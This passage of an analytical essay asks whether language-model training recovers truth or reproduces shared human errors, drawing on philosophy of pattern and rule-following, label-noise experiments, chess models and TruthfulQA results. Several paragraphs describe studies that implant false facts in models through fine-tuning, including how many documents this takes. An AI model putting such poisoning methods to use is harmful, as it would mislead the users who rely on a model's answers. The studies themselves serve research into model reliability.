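A code based on the eighty-to-twenty split records the Mercury endings in fewer bits than a plain copy, so the popular error passes Dennett's first test. It also passes the second, because it predicts what the next writer will probably put. The truth about Mercury fails both tests as a description of the writers, because a code that is nearly certain of "day" needs far more bits and usually mispredicts what they write.

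Dennett's tests thus support the empiricist reading where errors are shared, and are more favorable to the idealist one where errors are scattered. For example, in the exercise book with a tenth of its answers wrong, the rule of addition shortens the record, but the random slips still have to be listed one by one.

McAllister argues that the tests cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose the seventh reading in the table is 15. The flat line would miss by 8, twice its worst miss so far, but on McAllister's view this would show only that the flat line carries more noise than anyone thought. McAllister also challenges the test of short description by imagining an experiment in which a pattern with a real cause gives the shortest description. The experimenter then rearranges the other causes until a bogus pattern gives a shorter one. The test now selects the bogus pattern, even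 though the original cause is still there. Giving astronomy textbooks extra weight in the Mercury corpus has a similar effect.

This argument proves less than McAllister wants. An experimenter who arranges things so that the second pattern shortens the description has given that pattern a cause, which the test correctly detects. Likewise, the developer's choice of textbooks is a real feature of the reweighted corpus. Short description seems to be a decent guide to the whole process that produced the data but a poor way to pick out the part somebody had in mind.

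McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes all the variation in the data and so must cause every component into which someone can divide them. But a bank balance of £100 can be written as a deposit of £1,000,000 minus a withdrawal of £999,900, even if nobody made either transaction. A mathematician could likewise split a table of sea levels into the digits of pi and a remainder, which is the sea levels minus those digits. Whatever caused the sea levels explains the total, but need not explain either part.

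McAllister's examples better support the more modest claim that one data set can hold several real patterns. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the planet's mass is unevenly spread. It is also about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, currents and wind. Each of these differences is noise to someone studying another. Similarly, astronomers who recorded starlight ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on it, but a later researcher used those marks to trace ozone levels through the twentieth century.

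Similarly, facts about planets, popular beliefs about planets and the habits of people who write about planets all leave patterns in a corpus, and a model with a low loss has to capture some of each.

### When someone supplies the answers

Norelli and colleagues challenge Bogen and Woodward on different grounds, arguing that machine learning goes from data to a model and back to data without any phenomenon in between. One of their cases is a neural network that learned to detect lung cancer from scans. Networks of this type scored close to 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. Although doctors had treated size as the main sign of malignancy, the winning network in a 2017 competition could tell malignant lumps from benign ones of matching size without having been told which features to use.

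Norelli and colleagues concede that the network is a black box, so it does not reveal whether texture, shape or something else made the difference. They still say it provides a minimal explanation, because it showed that size matters less than people thought.

Their case shows that people can train a model toward a target without describing it. But people still had to supply the right answers. The competition's network learned from scans labelled malignant or benign on the basis of tissue samples and patient follow-up. Doctors had already chosen cancer as the phenomenon to detect and had detected it by means other than the scans. Pretraining has no equivalent, because the "right answer" for each passage is the next token, which comes from the same writer as the rest of the passage, with the same misconceptions.

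### Plus and quus

The correct answer to a sum does not depend on anyone's interests. But Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a person's past answers do not settle which rule the person was following.

Kripke considers a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. He defines a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's answers so far fit both functions. The person is then asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that someone who had meant quus all along should have answered 5, and asks what fact about the person makes 125 correct. Predicting the person's answers would not solve this puzzle, because even someone who knew them all in advance would still have to say which were mistakes.

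Suppose a pupil sometimes doesn't carry, so that 68 + 57 comes out as 115. The answers would be the same whether the pupil was adding and making slips or perfectly following a rule that drops the carry on just those occasions.

One reply is that the pupil means addition if disposed to answer with sums. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. If the rule were whatever the pupil is disposed to answer, forgetting to carry would never be an error.

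Defenders of the reply therefore idealise, asking what the pupil would answer with perfect attention, unlimited memory and endless time. Kripke objects that nobody knows what a person with an unlimited brain would say. To add that the ideal pupil makes no mistakes, we would already have to know which rule was right.

Some of these idealisations are practical with a language model. A user can set the temperature near 0, which yields "year". Or the user can put a table of planetary data in the prompt and give the model room to work through the arithmetic. A capable model may well then answer "day". Either procedure could be described as removing distractions to find out what the model really computes. Choosing between them requires a view about which answer the model ought to give.

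Kripke makes the related point that a machine's physical workings alone cannot determine whether it has malfunctioned, because that depends on what its designer meant it to do. The developers of a language model mean it both to predict text and to answer questions, and an 80 per cent probability of "year" is a success by the first standard but a failure by the second.

We can see how a model answers 68 + 57 by asking it, and an inductive bias such as a preference for simple rules may reliably produce 125. Kripke's argument gives no reason to expect 5 instead. It bears on whether we should describe answering 125 as recovering a rule or as fitting a set of answers.

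In Kripke's own solution, we say that someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough. This is plausible for the meanings of words, since a new usage stops being a mistake once every English speaker adopts it. It does not work for facts about Mercury, whose day would still be longer than its year if everybody believed otherwise.

### The ideal speaker

Even for grammar, Noam Chomsky takes the standard to be a grammar in the speaker's mind rather than common usage. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. For Chomsky, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener in a completely uniform community, who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by poor memory, distraction or errors, "random or characteristic". This idealisation removes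 habitual errors as well as occasional slips. Recorded speech is only evidence of this mental grammar.

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, Chomsky complained that some statistical work on language defines success as "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion he considered new in the history of science. Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) that accurate description and the search for principles have always gone together in science. Norvig accepts that engineering success is not the goal of science but counts it as evidence that a model has got something right.

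Norvig also disputes how well idealised rules work. English-speaking children learn the spelling rule "I before E except after C". Using letter counts from a trillion words of text, Norvig found that plain "I before E" gives the right order 79 per cent of the time and the full rule only 75 per cent, because of words like "science" and "species". A table of probabilities for longer strings of letters could be much more accurate, though Norvig admits it would offer little insight into why English spelling is the way it is.

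The best test in Norvig's essay compares two strings of words that Chomsky made famous in the 1950s. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical nonsense, and the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Neither had appeared in print, so Chomsky thought a statistical model of word sequences could not tell them apart. In 2001 Fernando Pereira showed that a simple model trained on newspaper text assigns the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, trained only on books published before Chomsky's example, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

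So a model can fit unanalysed text and still pick up a distinction that no sentence in the text states. This supports the idealist only slightly, because one pair of sentences is far from a whole grammar, and a model could rank the pair correctly without containing anything like a speaker's knowledge. Chomsky's complaint also concerns what counts as an explanation of human language, so it could still apply to a trained model that matched every speaker.

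Norvig's more basic objection is that languages may have no ideal form to recover. Plato could think of an ideal, eternal horse because people then believed that species never change. The horses painted on the cave walls at Lascaux are now extinct, and living horses are still evolving. Norvig holds that languages are products of a similar history of change. If he is right, the only ideal a model of English can approach is the usage of some group of speakers at some time, which is a source distribution.

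Other critics see Platonism on the statisticians' side. They argue that data science revives the Neoplatonist belief in a hidden mathematical order superior to anything the senses reveal. They note that Copernicus preferred a Sun-centred system for its symmetry, although its predictions were no better than the old system's. In their view, officials now show similar reverence for patterns found by computers, and give them more weight than the testimony of the people concerned, even if nobody can explain how the program reached its result.

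This criticism is about how people treat a model's output, and it could be true whichever reading of training is correct. A court that defers to a program's forecast of who will reoffend may be deferring to old prejudices that the program has fitted accurately. The criticism is a reason to be careful when talking about hidden ideals, but it is not evidence about where training leads.

### Error or invention

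Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet Norvig found the sentence "It quaked her bowels" in print. Under a strict grammar, either the sentence is an error or the rule must change, which would allow many unwanted sentences. A probabilistic model avoids this choice by giving the sentence a low probability, but that doesn't settle whether the writer made a mistake or was being inventive.

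Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, think this gap affects every stage of building a language model. They argue that an optimisation procedure can measure how improbable a text is but cannot distinguish error from invention. One of their examples is a herd of four-horned unicorns that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, described living in the Andes. The unicorns and a fabricated citation are both improbable and false, but only the citation is a defect.

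They argue that post-training narrows the language further. The usual penalty for straying from the pretrained model is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. It is infinite if the model gives any probability to text that had zero probability under the pretrained model, and tiny if the model stops producing text that was rare. Dropping a class of sentences that made up 1 per cent of the output adds less than 0.015 bits. If the Mercury model dropped the correct answer altogether, the penalty would be 0.32 bits.

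Hua and Raley are right about probability, since two equally improbable sentences can differ greatly in worth. Their claim is weaker for rewards. A rater who penalizes an invented citation but rewards an invented unicorn is distinguishing error from creative invention, and a reward model trained on many such ratings can learn some of the difference. Hua and Raley object that the ratings compress the tastes of an unrepresentative group of workers into a single number. If so, the standard comes from the raters and their employers' instructions, and a model that converges on it has learned what those people prefer.

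## What happens to mistakes in the training data

When a question has an answer that anyone can check, researchers can count the mistakes people make about it. They can also add mistakes to training data and see how a model trained on that data behaves. The model's behavior depends less on how many mistakes the data contains than on whether people make the same ones.

### One question with five options

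Suppose a quiz question has five options and 40 per cent of the people who write about it choose the right one. A model that fits their writing exactly gives the right option a probability of 40 per cent. How useful that is depends on the split of the other 60 per cent among the four wrong options.

If the errors are independent, they might spread evenly, with 15 per cent of the writers choosing each wrong option. At temperature 1 the model is right 40 per cent of the time, as often as the writers. But the right option is still the most probable, so near temperature 0 the model is right almost every time, even though most of the writers were wrong.

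Now suppose 45 per cent of the writers share one misconception and the remaining 15 per cent split evenly among the other three wrong options. The model is again right 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it repeats the misconception every time.

| Temperature | Right answers if errors spread evenly | Right answers if 45% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
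| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the writers share an error, lowering the temperature raises accuracy slightly at first, because it removes the three rare mistakes before it removes the right answer. The model's probabilities don't show whether a question is one on which the writers share an error. If anything, the misconception looks better supported, since its probability is 45 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the right answer when that was the most likely.

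Low-temperature sampling therefore favours the most common answer, even if only a minority of writers gave it. If there were a hundred equally common wrong answers, the right one could be the most common with only 2 per cent of writers giving it, provided the sample was large enough for such a small lead to show.

All of this assumes that the network fits the data exactly. A real network might memorise each mistake separately, or it might give the right answer a higher probability than its frequency in the data.

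### Images with the wrong labels

Before large language models existed, researchers studied both possibilities in image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. These networks are tiny by current standards, but the experiments are unusually clean because the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network with 1.6 million parameters learned every random label. It was right on 9.8 per cent of new photographs, about the same as guessing, compared with between 86 and 89 per cent when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand categories, another network learned 95.2 per cent of about a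 million random labels.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can learn the signal that remains in the labels while memorising the noise by brute force.

These networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, even in most of the tests that used standard techniques for discouraging memorisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If the networks could represent only simple patterns, they should have failed to fit the labels, and the failure would have been visible during training. So a network's limited capacity does not protect it from the mistakes in its data, and if it generalises well from true labels, something other than limited capacity must explain it.

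In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept the number of correctly labelled examples fixed and added 100 randomly labelled ones for each, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some random labels were right by chance, so out of every 101 labels for a given digit, on average 11 were correct and 10 were for each wrong digit. A network that matched those frequencies and sampled at temperature 1 would be right 11 per cent of the time. But classifiers normally report their most probable category, as a language model does near temperature 0, and the best network was right on 91 per cent of new digits.

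Accuracy also stayed high on harder pictures with less noise. It was above 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each clean one, the network's top five choices included the right category over 70 per cent of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues argue that a model can learn the right labels despite random ones because the random labels push its parameters in conflicting directions within a training step. These pushes roughly cancel, leaving a small but consistent push toward the right label. They then tested noise that cancels less well by making one wrong digit more common than the other wrong digits. Accuracy barely changed until that digit was almost as common as the right one, as expected if the right label only has to be more common than any single wrong label.

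Networks need more clean data to tolerate more label noise. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90 per cent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found what looks like the opposite. They relabelled every picture in CIFAR-10 as "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30 per cent of the cats to "object". "Animal" was still the best guess for any cat, and only 3 per cent of all the labels were wrong. They trained a network until it reproduced every training label. It then labelled roughly 30 per cent of the cats in new pictures as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

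A related test varied the share of one category's pictures that carried a particular wrong label. An ideal guesser would ignore the wrong label until it covered half of that category's pictures, then switch to it entirely. Instead, the network's error rate on new pictures rose roughly in line with the error rate in its training labels. The test counted the network's top choice for each picture, not its probabilities, so a lower temperature would not have removed the errors.

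This seems to happen because each new picture resembles a few of the training pictures. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that, under mild assumptions, the same thing happens with a program that copies the label of the most similar training picture. If 30 per cent of the cats have the wrong label, about 30 per cent of new cats will most closely resemble a mislabelled one. The effect also appeared in decision trees, which do not use cross-entropy.

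The two results probably differ mostly because of how far training went. Nakkiran and Bansal's effect disappeared when they stopped training early, before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. In most of the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the same picture appeared many times with conflicting labels, so no network could reproduce them all, and the lowest loss came from giving each label a probability equal to its frequency for that picture. But conflicting labels cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller test without repeated pictures gave almost the same accuracy.

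Language models are trained on most of their pretraining text about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise an isolated mistake. They have many more chances to learn a misconception that appears on thousands of pages. When developers make many passes over a small set of sample answers during post-training, the model is more likely to reproduce the noise in those answers, and sampling at a low temperature may not be enough to remove it.

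### Stronger than the players it learned from

Chess ratings give a direct measure of whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, begin with a proof that an exact fit alone cannot do so under simple assumptions. Several experts face the same range of positions, and for each position in the training data an expert chosen at random supplies the move. A model that minimises the loss then averages the experts:

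model's probability of a move = (expert 1's probability + … + expert *k*'s probability) / *k*

Suppose each move has a score for how good it is. Because the model averages the experts' probabilities, its expected score at temperature 1 is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. If one expert finds the right move 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the model finds it 60 per cent of the time.

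If always choosing a model's most probable move would beat the best expert it learned from, then sampling at a low enough temperature does too. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens when a single expert plays the best move but sometimes substitutes a random one, and when several experts have different strengths. Suppose two quiz contestants each know a different half of the topics and guess among five options on the rest, so each scores 60 per cent. On every question, the average of their answers gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent and each wrong option 10 per cent, so a model that has learned from both is almost always right near temperature 0.

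The team then trained models with 50 million parameters on games from a collection of about a billion from the website Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training text contained the moves and the result of each game, but not the players' ratings. The team did not give the models a view of the board or the rules. To measure the models' strength, the team had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

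At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement came mainly from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games played by the model capped at 1000 and compared its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different ways at critical moments.

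Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its data were less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, players chose less varied moves in the games capped at 1500 than in the games from weaker pools. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes scattered mistakes, but scattered mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players may see things that none of the weaker ones do, which averaging the weaker players' moves cannot supply.

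The figures on variety fit that explanation, but they don't rule out a simpler one. A 50-million-parameter model that receives the game only as text may be unable to play much better than 1500, whatever games it is trained on. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The comparison with an election is inexact because most positions in the data are unique after about the fifteenth move, so no group of players has voted on what to do. The model has to treat a new position as similar to others it has seen, and its internal representations did group positions partly by who was winning. The sampling rule lets the model play better than the players it learned from, but only because training has already pooled what many players do in similar positions.

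Zhang and colleagues say that the effect removes errors, and that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Three ways to outperform the sources

The proof that an exact fit never beats the best source assumes that every expert is equally likely to comment on every question. In practice, people write more about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can outperform each of its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes scattered errors. In skill selection, it benefits because knowledgeable people write most of the text on their own subjects. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could.

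Skill selection works even at temperature 1. Suppose an astronomer and a cook are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's, and each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject. Each would score 50 per cent on a quiz split equally between the two subjects. A model that exactly fits their combined text would score 90 per cent.

For two experts A and B, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model fitted to their combined text can outperform both only if

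average of (A's score − B's score) × (A's share of the text − B's share) > 0

For the astronomer and the cook, the average over the test questions is 0.8, because the expert with the higher score on each question also supplies 80 percentage points more of the text. If people wrote equally about every subject, the average would be zero.

In this case, the model outperforms each writer because it has fit their combined text, which was already right 90 per cent of the time, more often than either writer alone. The model has not improved on its source distribution, and the result is consistent with the empiricist reading.

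To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a network of invented facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could have learned the facts during pretraining. Simulated experts, who knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, wrote short paragraphs of simple sentences. The researchers trained models on these paragraphs and then had the models complete the facts.

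In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts, a model based on GPT-2 completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly near temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to a single expert's. The training and the fitted probabilities were the same at both temperatures, so the whole difference came from how the outputs were sampled.

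In the selection test, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. The models were almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about subjects they did not know. However, the researchers seem to have used a temperature near 0 here too, and they planted random errors, so denoising probably contributed to these scores.

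Each question in the generalisation test required two facts, such as the capital of the country where somebody was born, when one expert knew the country and another knew its capital. The experts in this test wrote nothing false, so the difficulty came from missing information. A model with a billion parameters learned the individual facts almost perfectly and also trained on 80,000 examples of two-step answers, each using only facts that a single expert knew. It correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. Phrasing the individual facts in different ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

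Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because at least one expert knows the answer to each step.

In the Mercury corpus, denoising fails because most of the writers make the same mistake. Selection fails too, because the twenty who know better supply only a fifth of the text on the question. Generalisation might still work if a question about Mercury leads the model to combine the planet's rotation and orbit, as the textbook exercises do, rather than repeat the popular comparison.

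### Falsehoods that are consistent

Mistakes in text often follow a pattern that a model can learn, unlike those in most of the image experiments. In the main tests, Krestnikov's small mathematical models preferred correct solutions only when the errors were random. A similar contrast appeared when the models wrote solutions near temperature 0. The largest of the original models solved 52.8 per cent of the problems after training on random errors but only 35.5 per cent after training on a consistent false rule.

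Much of that gap could come from how probability is split among the five options. When the wrong solutions take many forms, each gets little probability, so the correct one can be the most probable without having gained any. Krestnikov makes this point about the written solutions. It also led to the withdrawal of an earlier claim that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Two experiments had seemed to support that claim, but they compared the correct answer with only one alternative at a time.

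Even with all the wrong answers counted together, training gave correct solutions slightly more probability than their share of the data. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four random errors, a model that only matched frequencies would have given the correct solution 20 per cent of the probability. The largest original model gave it 36.1 per cent. With two errors per problem, it gave the correct solution 44.9 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from frequencies alone. So the model improves somewhat on its training data before anyone chooses a sampling temperature, at least when the errors are random.

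Making the errors predictable removed this advantage. In one set of experiments, a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer would appear, so the model could learn the pattern. The correct answers then received 43 to 45 per cent of the probability, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when the errors were unpredictable. This held for models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the models had moved toward the false answers or had only become less confident of the correct ones. Even with predictable errors, the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern.

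Consistency may not always protect a falsehood. In one exception, a consistent false rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct, and the largest original model gave the correct answer 55.6 per cent of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

Frequency mattered a great deal when the falsehood was consistent. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred it in 72 per cent of comparisons; at 80 per cent, they preferred it in 90 per cent. A similar test altered Wikipedia paragraphs with substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". After training on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs, the models showed no preference for the true versions.

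These models started with no knowledge. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead took pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on a mixture of true and false statements. The statements covered 52 facts, each paired with one plausible falsehood, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

When 10 per cent of the new statements were false, the models gave the planted falsehood 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to above 55 per cent when at least nine in ten were. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly constant, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming more undecided. Their preferences also tended to change suddenly, staying flat for long stretches of training and then flipping.

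Earlier knowledge gave some protection here, but less than we might expect if training approximated a hidden ideal. When every new statement was false, the models shifted visibly after only about 100,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, the largest that Churina and colleagues tested, gave the planted falsehood most often, about 64 per cent of the time.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact in a model typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents written for the purpose, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more. Using many different documents also helped with implausible claims. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, the model's agreement with one such claim in open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The effect of plausibility suggests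 that a claim is harder to fit when it conflicts with the rest of what a model has learned.

But direct questions may overstate how much a false claim affects a model's behaviour. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful documents. When asked directly, the models trained on falsehoods gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a game where they had to use the same facts to choose a card, they chose the one that matched the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models.

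Checking the direct answers can also miss damage. Tian and Rizoiu found that for some facts, the models still answered correctly, but their choices in the game shifted toward the planted falsehood. In their simplest forms, the two readings don't predict this, because training on the false documents neither replaced the true fact everywhere nor left it intact behind a false answer.

### Misconceptions in larger models

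If training fits popular errors along with everything else, a larger model should reproduce them more faithfully. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They distinguish imitating such misconceptions from ordinary failures to learn. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better training should fix that kind of error. But if a model repeats the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because people often write it, fitting the text more closely could make the problem worse.

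The best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same type. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

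Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their main tests. That should have removed many scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that was the most probable answer.

The way the questions were chosen does not seem to explain the result. The researchers wrote them with the largest GPT-3 model in mind and dropped many that it consistently answered correctly, but size had the same effect in GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use for filtering. Larger models also did better when the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with no misconception attached.

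The scoring rule somewhat favoured small models, because it counted "no comment" and irrelevant true remarks as truthful. Larger models generated more claims, so they had more chances to be wrong. Larger models still did worse than smaller ones in a multiple-choice version, where vague replies were impossible.

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. The best one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on the new version. Larger models seem to do better even without post-training, although the creators are unsure whether this holds for the original test, in which models write their own answers. Among models of similar general ability, those with post-training score substantially higher.

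These scores require some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6 per cent on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that most of them had not been exploiting the weakness.

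The new version also contains clues to the true answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a program could pick them out 68.9 per cent of the time from six features of their wording, again without the questions. For instance, a quarter of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. Removing the pairs with the strongest clues left 476 of 790, and on these the program did little better than chance. The ranking of models on the remaining pairs was much the same, so the progress does not seem to be just a matter of wording.

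The sampling rule cannot explain the reversal, because the 2021 models were already giving their most probable answers. Different answers are now the most probable. Post-training that rewards true answers has this effect.

The improvement in models without post-training is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at recognising that a factual question calls for the answer of a careful writer rather than a superstitious one. Developers have also changed how they select pretraining text. In addition, the benchmark's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so some newer models may have learned from pages that discuss them. The published scores do not separate these explanations, and only the first would mean that fitting the same text more closely had made a model's answers more truthful.

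## Whether training favours a simple rule behind the examples

Suppose an exercise book contains a thousand correct sums. A table of the thousand answers reproduces the book perfectly, as does the rule of addition, and as does every function that agrees with addition on those sums but gives wrong answers on all others. The training loss is the same for all of them, so if a network trained on the book gets new sums right, something other than the loss must have favoured addition.

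Training could approximate an ideal through the learner's inductive bias. If networks are biased towards simple rules, they could learn a rule that the training examples illustrate but don't state. This would support the idealist reading only if that rule is also the one people want.

### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described how an ideal learner could prefer simple explanations. The learner considers every computer program that outputs probabilities for the next symbol of a text. A program *k* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*k*, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each symbol, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program gave to that symbol. The learner's own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

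Because every program is part of the average, the learner gives any text at least 2^−*k* times the probability that a *k*-bit program gives it. Taking negative logarithms to base 2 turns this into a limit on total prediction error:

learner's total loss ≤ program's total loss + *k* bits

The limit holds for texts of any length, from any source. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a million symbols well, the learner's average loss is at most 0.001 bits per symbol worse than the program's. If some program describes the process that generated the text, the learner's probabilities converge on that program's, because the total extra loss is bounded.

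No computer can run this learner, because nobody can check every possible program. The length of a program also depends on the chosen programming language, although switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount.

The process that generates a text also generates its mistakes. If a tenth of the answers in the exercise book are wrong, a program that only adds gives those answers zero probability, so its weight drops to zero at the first mistake. The short program that remains adds the numbers and then replaces the answer at random one time in ten. Solomonoff's learner therefore comes to give the right answer to a new sum a probability of 90 per cent. Sampling at a low temperature would raise that to nearly 100 per cent.

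Simplicity gives less protection from an error that many writers share. A short formula gives the length of a planet's day from its rotation and orbit, and it predicts many astronomical tables. Suppose that describing the popular belief about Mercury takes another 100 bits. A program without those bits, which gives "day" a probability of 99 per cent, loses about 4.6 bits more on each casual passage than one that matches the writers. After 22 passages, this extra loss exceeds the 100 bits needed to describe the belief. From then on, the learner favours a program that contains the correct astronomy but gives "year" a probability of 80 per cent when the passage looks casual.

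A preference for short programs therefore works like Dennett's test of short description. Both separate a rule from irregular errors but not from regular ones. This fits Krestnikov's finding that correct solutions lost their advantage when a visible digit made the errors predictable.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Many researchers at AI companies, and many who study how networks work internally, suspect that deep learning is a practical version of Solomonoff's search. On this view, gradient descent, which lowers the loss in repeated small steps, tends to find short programs built from reusable parts, even though it doesn't list programs and compare their lengths.

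Their argument starts from the number of parameters a network needs to approximate an arbitrary smooth function, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Keeping the error below a tenth can require ten times as many parameters for each additional input. A photograph may have a million inputs, so a network could not recognise photographs unless the task had some structure that made it easier.

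Advocates of program search think the structure is like that of a program, which breaks a problem into small steps and reuses them. Mathematicians have found functions that a deep network can compute with a modest number of parameters but a shallow network needs exponentially many to compute. These tend to be functions that a program would calculate in stages.

Researchers have also found stages of this kind inside trained networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and traced a unit that responds to dogs' heads back to earlier units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Units that detect edges helped the network recognise many different objects.

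Program search would explain why the image classifiers that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained generalised from true labels but only memorised random ones. A fairly short program can match pictures of cats to the label "cat", but random labels can't be described much more briefly than by listing them all. Separately trained networks also develop similar representations, which may be further evidence.

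In the online discussion *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry consider how gradient descent could favour short programs without measuring their length. Lucius counts the programs that are exactly 100 bits long. A hypothesis that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2^80 of these programs express it. A hypothesis that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so about a thousand times fewer programs express it. A random draw therefore favours the shorter hypothesis by the same factor as Solomonoff's weights. Similarly, a simple function might constrain fewer of a network's parameters and so take up much more of the space that training searches.

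Some experiments fit this argument. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite findings that networks with random parameters are biased toward simple functions, and that they appear to learn increasingly complex functions as training continues. They also cite a test of compression, which is equivalent to prediction. Chinchilla, trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, so the regularities it had learned evidently applied to more than English prose.

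The program-search view has two large gaps, which its advocates acknowledge. Nobody has defined what a program is in a network whose parameters vary continuously. Gradually changing one network's parameters into another's changes its behaviour smoothly, with no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. Nobody can explain, either, how training's small local steps would find short programs efficiently, when the known general search methods take exponential time.

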